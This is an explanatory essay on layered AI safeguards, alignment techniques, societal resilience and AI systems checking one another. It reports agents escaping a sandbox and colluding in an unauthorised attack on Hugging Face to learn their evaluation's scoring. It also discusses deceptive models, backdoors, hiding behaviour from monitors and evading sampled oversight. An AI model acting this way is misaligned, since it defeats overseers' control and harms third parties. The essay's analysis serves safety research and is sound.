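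An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* said that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's terms, he was calling the failure structural. Attorney General Bonta calls it the predictable result of an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety. The two descriptions are compatible. If competition produces such cultures, a judgment against one company would do most good by making carelessness more expensive for all of them. The California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) similarly presents the case as a question of who should bear the cost of protecting the public from OpenAI's experiments.

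The RAISE Act has not taken effect, and the Illinois audits have not begun. There is no public evidence that the Bletchley Declaration, the White House accord or the US–China dialogue has changed how any developer trains or tests its models, though the accord and the dialogue are only a few months old.

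## Can several imperfect safeguards add up to a reliable one?

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 began when OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment that should have held them. In their 2014 survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy had recommended confinement only as a first line of defence, warning that it might give teams a false sense of security and would not hold a superhuman system. They added that confinement is much less reliable for an AGI that was not designed for it, and that relying on it alone is risky even for one that was.

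An obvious remedy is what engineers call defence in depth, which means using several protections so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Parts of this idea were in circulation by 2014. The survey describes checks that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had proposed for a boxed AGI. Its operators could mix questions with known answers with real ones, leave tempting resources in places it must not touch, and give several different AGIs the same problem to see whether their answers agree. The three also considered nesting virtual worlds, so that an AGI that left one would still be inside the next, but concluded that this was not very promising. One reason for doubt is that the barriers are all of the same kind, so whatever gets an AGI past the first may well get it past the rest. Bostrom later accepted in his book that several independent safety mechanisms should improve the odds, though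 only as a supplement to good motives in the AI.

Since then, layering has moved from a supplement to the main plan. Leonard Dung of Ruhr University Bochum and Florian Mai of the University of Bonn call the older approach, which looks for one extremely dependable technique, the "unitary model". *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) argues that no single technique is likely to be as reliable as catastrophic risks demand, so people have to combine techniques to reach that reliability. Whether this works depends on whether the techniques are independent, as in Bostrom's remark.

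### The arithmetic of layers

If a developer has three safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, and the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. With ten such safeguards, Dung and Mai calculate, the chance that all fail together is one in ten billion. But if all ten always fail at the same time, that chance is still 10%, and the other nine add no protection beyond the first.

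Real safeguards fall somewhere in between, because they can share a weakness. A common-cause failure is one in which a single cause defeats several safeguards at once. Let c be the probability of the common cause, q the probability that a safeguard fails when the common cause is absent, and n the number of safeguards. The probability that they all fail is

c + (1 − c)qⁿ

The first term covers cases where the common cause occurs and every safeguard fails. The second covers cases where it doesn't occur and every safeguard fails independently.

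Now let c be 5%, and keep each safeguard's total failure rate at 10%, so that it looks exactly as good as before to anyone who tests it alone. Then q must satisfy 0.05 + 0.95q = 0.1, which gives about 5.3%. The results are:

| Safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a 5% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.26% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.001% |

With three safeguards, the common cause makes total failure fifty times as likely. Adding a fourth of the same kind barely helps, and no number of them can bring the probability below 5%. A less reliable safeguard helps far more if the common cause doesn't affect it. Adding one that fails 30% of the time would reduce the probability of total failure from 5.01% to 1.5%. Dung and Mai therefore recommend that researchers often prioritize techniques with unusual weaknesses over techniques that fail less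 often but fail at the same time as the others.

Testing each safeguard separately cannot show which column of the table applies, so the developer has to test them together. If 59 joint trials pass without a total failure, the developer can rule out a total failure rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% or more takes about 3,000 trials. Even then, the trials are informative only if the common cause could have arisen in them.

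The false sense of security that worried Sotala and Yampolskiy is another way safeguards can depend on each other. Suppose a team's reviewers miss a dangerous system 10% of the time, and the team adds a box that also fails 10% of the time. If nothing else changes, harm gets through 1% of the time. If the reviewers relax because of the box and miss half the dangerous systems, the figure is 5%. If they stop reviewing altogether, it is 10%, the same as before the box. The team is worse off only if its confidence also leads it to run more dangerous systems, which is quite possible.

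Human supervision has a similar problem. The survey cites APACHE, an expert system that advises doctors, and the concern that doctors who trusted it might come to follow its recommendations automatically and find them hard to challenge. People often trust automated systems more than they should, which is called automation bias. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists this bias among the weaknesses of keeping a human in the loop. Governments commissioned this series of assessments at the Bletchley summit, and more than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition.

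### When someone is looking for the gap

The calculation so far assumes that nothing is trying to get around the defences. This is reasonable for honest mistakes. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind say that when there is no adversary, standard safety engineering such as testing can reduce risk drastically, and they leave AI mistakes out of their plan for that reason. Misuse and misalignment do involve an adversary, which is a person in misuse and the AI system itself in misalignment.

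If there are ten kinds of attempt to cause harm, and three safeguards each stop nine kinds completely and the tenth not at all, then each safeguard fails against 10% of random attempts. If all three have the same gap, 10% of random attempts succeed, but an adversary who knows the gap succeeds every time. If the gaps are in different places, no attempt succeeds, however clever the adversary. A 10% failure rate therefore describes a safeguard facing a particular mix of attempts, and an adversary changes that mix in response to the safeguards. This means that c in the formula is no longer a frequency that someone can measure and then rely on. If a common cause exists and the adversary can find it and bring it about, c is close to 1.

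An adversary can also try repeatedly. If all the safeguards fail together 0.1% of the time, about 700 independent attempts give a better than even chance of success. If they fail together 5% of the time, 14 attempts are enough. Detection reduces this risk. If each failed attempt has a 10% chance of exposing the adversary and ending the campaign, the chance of eventual success is about 1% in the first case and 34% in the second, even if the adversary would otherwise go on forever. So a safeguard that only raises an alarm can be very useful, provided that somebody acts on it.

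Developers train models to resist known attacks, and attackers look for new ones. Bengio and colleagues report developers' own figures for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material a model will read. The share of attacks that succeeded within ten attempts fell for major models released between May 2024 and August 2025, but remained relatively high. One public exercise produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

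Shah and colleagues try to allow for this by giving testers an advantage over real attackers, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or looser thresholds. They also want the testers to be separate from the people who build the safeguards. If one group did both jobs, its blind spots would be another common cause of failure, affecting the safeguards and the tests alike.

A deceptive AI system, of the kind in Bostrom's treacherous turn, would be an especially bad common cause of failure. It might get good marks in training, pass the tests before release and satisfy an outside auditor, all by the same deception. No one has shown that a current system does this as a long-term plan, but a milder version already makes testing harder. Bengio and colleagues write that since early 2025 it has become more common for models to tell tests from real use, which weakens every safeguard that relies on test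 results.

Safeguards can also weaken one another. If a developer uses a monitor to spot bad behaviour and then trains the model on the monitor's verdicts, the model may learn to hide the behaviour from the monitor instead of giving it up. The monitor and the training would then no longer be separate safeguards. Shah and colleagues suggest that developers may want to monitor a system during training without training on the results, which gives up some useful information to keep the monitor independent.

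### Do alignment techniques fail together?

Dung and Mai examined whether techniques for aligning AI systems have the same weaknesses, a question that, to their knowledge, nobody had studied in its own right. They considered seven techniques. In learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training favours the answers they prefer. In learning from AI feedback, another model rates the answers according to written principles. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model in the hope that the model will outperform it. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Representation engineering locates patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and adjusts them. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and answers questions but pursues no goals. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into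 easier pieces for weaker AI systems, and their combined work is used to train a stronger one.

They then asked whether each technique might fail under seven conditions:

- Cost: developers won't pay for the technique, mainly in lost performance.
- Capability: AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- Deception: models start to fake good behaviour early in their development.
- Collusion: AI systems cooperate against the people using them.
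- Spillover: narrow training, for example on writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.
- Judging: checking a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Generalisation: a model that behaves well in training behaves dangerously in new situations.

Their summary table comes to this, where "yes" means that the technique may fail under the condition:

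| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Spillover | Judging | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
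| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The three techniques that are cheap and fit easily into current training share five weaknesses. Human feedback has only those five, so adding the other two techniques covers none of them. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, leaving only generalisation uncovered. But it is still unclear whether debate works in practice and whether developers can combine it with their present methods. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have different weaknesses from the cheap techniques, but they are the two that developers are least likely to pay for.

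Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on their own judgements about techniques that are partly untried. Their discussion of individual techniques doesn't always match their table. In the text, they also count extreme capability as a weakness of Scientist AI, and they write that iterated amplification may be open to deception and collusion, which would give it four weaknesses instead of the two in the table. They recommend both techniques for having the fewest weaknesses. That is plausible for Scientist AI, but iterated amplification ties with representation engineering in the table and does worse in the text.

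A shared weakness is also milder than the common cause in the formula, which always defeats every safeguard. Suppose that under a condition which arises 5% of the time, each of three safeguards fails half the time, independently of the others. If each one's total failure rate is still 10%, all three fail together about 0.7% of the time, compared with 0.1% if they were fully independent and about 5% if the condition always defeated all three. The table of yeses and noes doesn't show which of these cases applies. Dung and Mai cite one experiment, by Hubinger and colleagues in 2024, in which three standard techniques together failed to remove a "backdoor", a hidden trigger that made a model misbehave. The researchers had planted the backdoor themselves, so the result shows that a joint failure is possible but gives little evidence of how often one would arise naturally.

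Cost differs from the other conditions because an expensive technique fails by going unused, and it is the hardest condition for a developer to remove alone. A company in a close race may skimp on training, testing and monitoring all at once, and adding technical safeguards can't remove this common cause of failure. Dung and Mai think that publicly funded projects may be better placed than private companies to pursue expensive techniques, and that political action is central to making developers willing to pay for safety. So even a purely technical defence in depth depends on the kind of societal response that Sotala and Yampolskiy put in a separate category.

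### Society as one of the layers

Dung and Mai left out monitoring, safety evaluations and governance, but say these are promising parts of a defence in depth because they are so different from training methods. Bengio and colleagues consider a wider range of technical, organisational and societal safeguards. They use James Reason's "Swiss cheese" picture of accidents, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and harm gets through only where the holes line up. They compare this with infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing are each imperfect but together cut the risk substantially. For a biological attack planned with the help of AI, one slice might be a control on laboratory materials, which doesn't involve the AI model.

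They use the word "resilience" for a society's ability to cope when the other safeguards have failed, and divide the measures into four kinds. The examples are theirs:

| Kind of measure | Biological attack | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Resist: make the shock less likely or less severe | Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Stronger login checks; regular searches for weaknesses |
| Absorb: keep vital services running | Early detection, contact tracing, quarantine | Isolating infected systems while backups take over |
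| Recover: restore normal life | Stockpiles of vaccines and medicines | Rebuilding from offline copies |
| Adapt: reduce the harm of the next shock | Stronger international rules on biosecurity | Incentives for security; incident reports |

None of the societal proposals in the 2014 survey resembles anything in the bottom half of this table. That made sense for a disaster that would be sudden and final, but it makes less sense for the smaller harms that AI systems had begun to cause by 2026.

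Societal measures combine well with the safeguards inside a model because the two share few weaknesses. An offline copy of a hospital's records is equally useful whether the attacker was a criminal, a person misusing a chatbot or an agent that escaped from a laboratory. Societal measures also protect against developers who take no precautions, whereas a developer's own safeguards cover only its own systems. If five developers each have a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster and a sixth has a 10% chance, the chance of at least one disaster is about 10.4%, nearly all of it from the sixth. Sotala and Yampolskiy had made the same point about confinement.

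But societal measures can fail together. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights still ran late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work. Bengio and colleagues also warn that AI tools for defence may help attackers. Software that finds security flaws for a system's owner will find them for an intruder too, so a measure meant as an extra safeguard could weaken another.

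Evidence that any of this works against AI-related harm is sparse, as Bengio and colleagues admit. Most of their examples come from earlier disasters that didn't involve AI. Funding is also limited. Britain's AI Security Institute offered up to £4 million for projects on protecting societal systems, and the OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion to a group of causes that includes AI resilience. By comparison, private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024, and OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project involves pledges of $500 billion over four years. Resilience benefits everyone a little, so no single company has much reason to pay for it. Governments would have to fund it or change the incentives.

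Resilience also helps only with harms that leave a functioning society behind, and would do little after a permanent loss of control. Bengio and colleagues note that defence in depth mainly addresses accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, and may matter less for risks that come from AI's wide use across society. Gradual disempowerment is the clearest example, because the process Kulveit and colleagues describe would weaken the voters, courts and agencies that are supposed to act as safeguards.

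### How the laboratories use the idea

Google DeepMind's 2025 plan explicitly applies defence in depth to misuse. Shah and colleagues would first train the model to refuse harmful requests and, if researchers can find a way, remove its dangerous abilities. As another layer, they would monitor the model's use and restrict who has access to it, with strong security to prevent theft. They add "societal readiness", such as using AI to patch weaknesses in critical infrastructure quickly, to limit what someone could do with a dangerous ability they did obtain. They plan two lines of defence against misalignment. They would train the model to have the right aims, and they would also treat it as an untrusted insider, limiting and monitoring what it does.

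OpenAI's layered safeguards date mostly from after the Hugging Face incident, which the company says showed that it should not rely on sandboxing (running software in a closed environment) alone. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI posted on 18 November 2026, says the company trains its frontier models without live internet access, inside sandboxes that limit what they may do. Virtual machines separate the work from the underlying computer, and a network perimeter cuts off the whole cluster. This setup looks much like the nested worlds that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered unpromising, so it matters that the company also monitors the models and reviews their safety before each new stage. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet from inside the sandboxes. This tests the barriers together, as any estimate of their combined reliability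 requires, though models from one developer may share blind spots with the model under test.

During training, when OpenAI is least sure of a model's alignment, it depends more on sandboxing and monitoring. As the model gains wider access, OpenAI depends more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. Sotala and Yampolskiy recommended roughly this order, with confinement for the early period and good values for systems that act freely. However, they expected something close to a guarantee of those values before anyone relied on them, and OpenAI doesn't offer one.

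Companies are starting to write safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and trace them to safety-critical industries. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

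The accompanying guidelines, as described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Several help keep the safeguards independent of one another. Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the model has no reason to disguise it from the monitors. Records of agents' actions should go into storage that nobody can alter, so that an agent that gets past one safeguard cannot erase the evidence. A live monitoring system should be able to pause a run and alert staff. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and do not cover OpenAI's internal or public use of its models.

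A safety case could help deal with common causes, because whoever writes it has to state why they believe the safeguards won't all fail together, and critics can then challenge that reason. Shah and colleagues distinguish a case based on inability, which argues that a model isn't capable of serious harm, from one based on red teaming, which argues that the safeguards withstand determined testers. Inability is the simpler argument, but it is becoming harder to make. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Shah and colleagues say that current red-teaming methods can measure how hard it is to get at a dangerous ability, but that more research is needed to relate this to overall risk. Developers therefore don't have a dependable value for q, and have even less idea of c.

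Shah and colleagues also assume that AI capabilities won't leap far ahead without a matching increase in computing power and research effort, so they can find flaws in their safeguards as models improve. Their plan covers the next several steps in capability and leaves the novel risks of superintelligence to future work. Google DeepMind's use of defence in depth is therefore compatible with the near consensus of 2014 that external constraints are useless against a truly superintelligent system.

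## Can AI systems be made to check one another?

People who cannot contain an AI much more intelligent than themselves might get other AI systems to do it for them. Sotala and Yampolskiy call this AGI enforcement. They cite the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1970 raised the problem of people guarding machines far more intelligent than themselves. In most of the proposals in their survey, many AGIs of similar strength watch one another. One proposal has a chain of AGIs, each watching the next one up, with people at the bottom.

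### The early proposals

The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall expected a great variety of AGIs, and thought that those with a moral design, or with aims that matched human interests, would keep the unsafe ones in check. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his book *Beyond AI*, he argues that people have become more moral as they have become smarter, so AIs free of humanity's animal heritage could become more moral than people. He offers this as an alternative to a hard takeoff in which a psychopathic AI suddenly dominates the world. The argument is weak. Moral progress among people may owe as much to laws and schools as to intelligence, and according to the survey, high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. The moral AGIs would also have to be strong or numerous enough to restrain the unsafe ones.

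Goertzel and Pitt, who had predicted the "AGI Sputnik", proposed a community of AGIs of roughly equal intelligence, in which the others would stop any member that started to "go off the rails". They assumed that the members would share roughly similar ethics, and thought the community would work better if its members could inspect much of one another's minds. This favoured AGIs that store their knowledge as explicit statements. Developers have since built their leading systems from neural networks, whose contents are hard to read, so an AI overseer has to rely mostly on what another system writes and does.

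Stuart Armstrong, who later co-wrote the 2013 race model, proposed the chain. In *Chaining God*, Armstrong (2008) argues that limited humans can guide a supremely intelligent AI, though he grants that the idea seems ridiculous. People would check an AGI only slightly above their own level, that AGI would check one slightly above itself, and so on up to a superintelligence. People are bad at predicting the consequences of a moral system but good at judging whether a given consequence is acceptable, so the AI would predict the consequences and people would judge them. In the abstract for an Oxford seminar, Armstrong wrote that this reduces the hard problem of friendliness to "the somewhat easier problem of trust".

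Armstrong called the idea political, because the result would depend on decisions people made along the way, and imperfect, because it aimed for a very good outcome instead of the best one. The AI Alignment Forum's wiki entry on the proposal lists further drawbacks. Development would take longer, because each AGI could improve on its predecessor only as far as its predecessor could understand, and the chain would learn only from the values people hold now.

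Unlike layered safeguards, a chain fails if any one link fails. If each of 20 links passes on human standards correctly 99% of the time, and the links fail independently, the whole chain works about 82% of the time. At 95% per link, it works only 36% of the time. For the chain to work 95% of the time, each link could fail no more than about once in 390 times. Smaller steps between the AGIs would make each judgement easier but add links. Armstrong admitted that communication could break down somewhere along the chain, and that one system might misjudge the mind of a smarter one.

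### The objections of 2014

Sotala and Yampolskiy think the chain replaces the problem of building a safe AI with one that has more parts and may be harder. Somebody still has to build a trustworthy AGI for the bottom of the chain, which may be no easier than building a trustworthy superintelligence.

They view the community of equals more favorably, because no member has to control a more intelligent mind. A worldwide network of mildly superintelligent AGIs might even notice a takeoff early and stop it. But the network would protect people only against individual AGIs that go wrong. If most members had the same flawed programming, nobody would be left to police them. The members might also unite against people instead of the offenders.

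AI systems that check one another could also be overpowered by a stronger newcomer. Whether a takeoff is too fast to stop depends on who is trying to stop it, and Sotala and Yampolskiy suggest that even a network a hundred times more intelligent than one made only of humans might meet an AGI that could overcome it. Goertzel and Pitt had conceded this possibility, though they hoped that a single member would struggle to seize all the others' resources in time. Goertzel also considered an "AGI Nanny", a single system that would watch the world and prevent anyone from building a more advanced AGI until people understood the technology better. The nanny would have no equals to threaten it, but people would have to trust it completely.

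Sotala and Yampolskiy add that there may be no natural line between a collection of AGIs and one AGI distributed over many machines. Developers are also likely to reuse earlier techniques, so the AGIs in a community might be more alike than their number suggests. They conclude that mutual checking is a way to implement internal constraints, not an independent proposal. On this view, people would first have to make most of the AGIs safe, and mutual checking would then deal with the exceptions.

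### Could flawed systems still be useful checks?

That last step treats an AGI as either safe or unsafe, but a system might be unsafe in one respect and still reliable in the respect that matters for a particular check. Suppose one system hoards computing power and another flatters its users. If the first has no reason to hide the other's flattery and the second has no reason to hide the other's hoarding, each can report on the other, even though neither could be trusted with much power. The survey itself recommends comparing the answers of several different AGIs to catch deception, which can work even if none of them is wholly trustworthy.

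False alarms also matter, because people stop responding to a system that raises too many. If one of 10,000 actions is harmful, a checker that catches 90% of harmful actions but flags 5% of harmless ones would raise about 500 false alarms. If people responded only when a second checker of the same quality agreed, and the two made independent mistakes, people would face about 25 false alarms and catch the harmful action 81% of the time. If the two always made the same mistakes, the second checker would remove none of the false alarms.

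Deliberate conspiracy is harder to rule out, because systems with very different goals could all gain from getting people out of the way. But they would have to share the gains. Suppose ten systems could seize control together and split the world's resources equally, but would get nothing if they failed. Suppose also that people have promised 1% of those resources to any system that exposes the plot. A system that wants as many resources as possible for its own goal would then join only if it thought the plot had more than a 10% chance of success. With two conspirators, each would get half, and the threshold would fall to 2%.

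If all the systems have the same goal, however, it doesn't matter to any of them which one ends up with the resources. Each counts all the resources as its own gain, so the threshold is 1% however many systems there are. A thousand copies of one system are therefore no harder to unite than two. In practice, the promise would also have to be believable, and an informer would need protection from the others.

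The survey was right that mutual checking needs some safety in the individual systems, but it does not need most of them to be safe in general. The systems' faults and interests do have to differ, and they might not in an AGI community with "roughly similar ethics" if those ethics were subtly wrong.

### Services and markets

Eric Drexler discussed collusion between AI systems in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute. As an alternative to a single general agent, he describes a large set of narrow systems, which he calls comprehensive AI services. One of these services is developing new services, so AI could speed up AI research without any single agent that rewrites itself.

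Drexler thinks people could prevent collusion among such systems fairly easily. Developers could use systems with different designs, knowledge and objectives, prevent them from building up a shared history, and reward some of them for finding faults in the work of others. To collude, every system able to expose the plan would then have to stay silent. This answers the survey's objection that AI systems could unite against people, as long as the systems are kept different. Developers may not want to do that, because one agent that can complete a whole project is often more convenient than a set of separate services.

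In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that general ability might first appear in a group of agents, none of which is an AGI by itself. They call this "patchwork AGI." For example, one agent might plan a project, a second search for data, and a third write the code. Tests of each model before release could miss what the group can do. Tomašev and colleagues want safety research to cover the interactions between agents as well as the agents themselves.

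Their main proposal is a virtual economy, closed off from the human one or only partly open to it, in which agents deal with each other under rules that people have designed. It combines several mechanisms, and each of them has a fairly obvious weakness:

| Mechanism | How it restrains an agent | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Limited access to the outside economy | Keeps a failure among agents from spreading | Much useful work needs outside access |
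| Market rules and prices | Make harmful conduct unprofitable | Agents may find profitable conduct that the rules don't cover |
| Permissions | Give an agent only the tools and data its role needs | Agents with different permissions can pool them |
| Reputation | Gives more trust to agents with a good record | A deceptive agent can behave well until the stakes are high |
| Audit | Lets people trace who did what | There may be too many records for people to read |
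| Automatic halts | Stop trading when activity looks abnormal | Slow or ordinary-looking harm doesn't trigger them |

Human economies use all of these mechanisms, and none requires an agent to have good values. Reputation carries over least well from people to AI, because a developer can replace the model behind an agent overnight, and a thousand copies can use a record that one of them earned. Somebody, such as a company, an industry body or a state, also has to run the economy and exclude agents that break its rules, so the proposal depends on the kind of institution that the early surveys treated as a separate response.

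### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation and many co-authors, describes three ways that systems of many agents fail. Agents miscoordinate when they share a goal but fail to achieve it together. They come into conflict when their goals differ and the struggle between them causes harm. They collude when they cooperate in a way that people don't want, as competing sellers do when they keep prices high.

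These failures make mutual checking harder to arrange, because a measure against one can encourage another. Agents with different training are less likely to collude, but they may also misunderstand each other. Two self-driving cars that learned different conventions about who gives way could block an ambulance even though both were trying to let it through. Agents given opposing interests so that they will report on each other may also sabotage or falsely accuse each other. And agents trained to cooperate may also become better at cooperating against their overseers.

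Collusion does not require a plot. Economists who studied petrol stations in Germany found that profit margins rose after all the local competitors adopted pricing software, but not where only some had. There was no evidence that anyone had told the programs to fix prices. Each could have learned that undercutting a rival provokes a quick response. An auditor looking for secret messages between the stations would have found nothing, since the prices themselves were enough to coordinate on.

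Hammond and colleagues also argue that safe individual systems don't guarantee a safe group. This challenges the 2014 survey's conclusion, which reduced mutual checking to making individual AGIs safe. Each pricing program might do exactly what its owner wants while customers pay more. A society of well-behaved agents would still need rules for dealing with each other, much as companies with law-abiding managers still need competition law.

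### How alike are the models?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) bears on the hope that AI systems will have different faults. It examined more than 350 language models. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

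Goel and colleagues' *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge tends to give higher marks to models similar to itself. An AI overseer may therefore be most lenient towards systems that make the same mistakes it does.

These results weaken the case for catching errors by comparing two systems' answers. A comparison can't detect the error when both systems give the same wrong answer, so at the 60% rate it would miss most cases where both are wrong. It would still catch the other 40%, along with every case where only one system errs. Using checkers from rival companies also helps less than one would expect, especially among the strongest models, which people would most want as overseers.

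However, the measurements cover exam questions, not conduct. Two models that share a misconception about chemistry might also share a tendency to deceive people, because developers train their models on much of the same text and by similar methods, but nobody can infer that from test scores. Researchers would have to measure how often different models let the same misconduct pass, and whether they do so more often when the offending model is similar to the one judging it.

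### The agents of July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the largest known case of AI agents acting together against their developer's wishes. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, investigated it and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined the attack, which nobody had authorised. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but they had communicated on a large scale. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation they were taking was scored.

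About 500 agents did not join the attack, but that doesn't mean they tried to stop or report it. Some may have declined, and others may have been busy elsewhere. Whatever they did, it did not end the attack quickly. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days after it was over, and OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible.

The case is strong evidence against assuming that agents will restrain each other unprompted. It also fits the reasoning about conspirators with the same goal. The agents came from one developer, presumably ran on the same or closely related models, and were all taking the same evaluation, so they had much to gain from cooperating and little to compete over. They were more like a single system than the varied population Hall had imagined. Contact between them also undermined any independence they might have had,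 because an agent that has read another's plan can no longer judge it independently.

But the incident was not a test of mutual policing. OpenAI had not appointed any of these agents as guards, and there is no sign that it had offered them a reward for reporting one another. A monitor from a different developer that could read the agents' conversations but not join them might have done much better. The incident provides little evidence about that arrangement, or about agents with opposed interests. It does suggest that anyone who relies on copies to check one another should test them together, in conditions where they can communicate in ways the designers did not intend.

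### Does it take a superintelligence to stop one?

All of these cases involve systems that people can still investigate afterwards. A superintelligence raises a more basic worry. If only another superintelligent agent could prevent it from taking over, people would need superintelligent guards. But a group of guards strong enough to stop a takeover is also strong enough to carry one out. Unless people could prevent the guards from working together, they would face the same risk of takeover from the guards.

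The supposition is plausible but not certain. Defenders who start early can do a lot even if they are less intelligent than the attacker. They can repair software, secure laboratories and data centres, and keep weapons off networks before any superintelligence exists. Drexler's account suggests that they could use narrow AI for much of this work, without needing guards that have long-term aims of their own.

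The main counterargument is that a superintelligence might find a strategy that people would never have thought of or couldn't recognise until too late. Defenders have to block every workable strategy, because an attacker needs only one. People would probably need very capable AI to search for these strategies, and a disloyal AI could conceal one it found. Using several AIs with different training would make this harder, since each would have to leave out the same strategy.

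Overseers also have to look at enough of what a system does. If they check one action in a hundred, chosen at random, and a takeover takes ten actions, they miss it about 90% of the time. If it takes 500 actions, they miss it less than 1% of the time. Even when they catch it, they have to respond before the system finishes, which can be hard if a fast system does everything at once. AI overseers are attractive if only because they can read every action, at a speed no human staff could match.

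Mutual checking is much more promising for AI near the human level. People can still verify some of the overseers' reports themselves, and they can plant offences to see which overseers report them. An overseer that recognised the plants could report those and ignore the real offences, so the test would become less informative as the overseers became more capable. The risk of a stronger newcomer, which the survey raises, would also matter less at this stage, as long as no system moved far ahead of the rest. How long AI would stay near the human level depends on the speed of takeoff.

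## Did these responses return because people came to expect a slower takeoff?

Integration into law and the economy was the response in the early surveys that depended most explicitly on the speed of takeoff. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought it could work only in a soft takeoff, and Bostrom called it unreliable in a fast or medium one. Anyone who later came to expect a slower takeoff therefore had a reason to reconsider it. The same applies to much of AI governance, because regulators learn by correcting mistakes, and to AI overseers, which are most useful while AI stays near the human level. Between 2014 and about 2020, many AI risk researchers moved towards expecting a more gradual takeoff, so this explanation is at least plausible.

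### Why Bostrom expected a fast takeoff

In the simple model of takeoff in Bostrom's book, a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort that goes into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. He calls these optimisation power and recalcitrance, respectively. The effort comes partly from the people working on the system and partly, as it gets better at such work, from the system itself. The crossover is his term for the moment when the system's own contribution overtakes everyone else's.

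He thought the difficulty of improving AI might be low near the human level. A project might lack only one insight, the computers needed to run thousands of copies of the finished program might already exist, and a machine that had learned to read well could absorb whole libraries. Effort would also rise, since money would pour into a project that seemed close to success. He therefore considered a slow takeoff improbable. But according to AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, he called a takeoff slow only if it lasted decades or centuries. A moderate takeoff lasted months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

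The result depends heavily on how the difficulty changes as the system improves. In the following illustration, with invented figures, a system has just reached the crossover. Its ability is 1, people contribute a constant effort of 1, and ability is growing at the same initial rate in all three cases:

| Difficulty of further improvement | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 3 years |
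|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to ability | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| Stays the same | 1.6 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 39 |
| Falls as ability rises (halves when ability doubles) | 1.8 | 4.7 | No limit | No limit |

In the last case the formula's result becomes infinite after about eight months, so in practice some limit that the model leaves out would stop the growth first. In the first case a system that does most of the research on itself still improves at a modest, nearly constant pace. Self-improvement therefore does not guarantee a fast takeoff, and the three cases would look almost the same in the early months. Nobody could measure the difficulty in 2014, and Bostrom's view of it was a judgement.

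### The case for a gradual takeoff

Robin Hanson, the main advocate of integration, had debated this in 2008 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Berkeley institute where Sotala worked. Yudkowsky expected one system to improve itself rapidly and outpace the rest of the world, while Hanson expected progress to be spread across the whole economy. Paul Christiano later took over the gradualist side, according to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. His *Takeoff speeds* (2018) revisited some of Hanson's arguments and added others.

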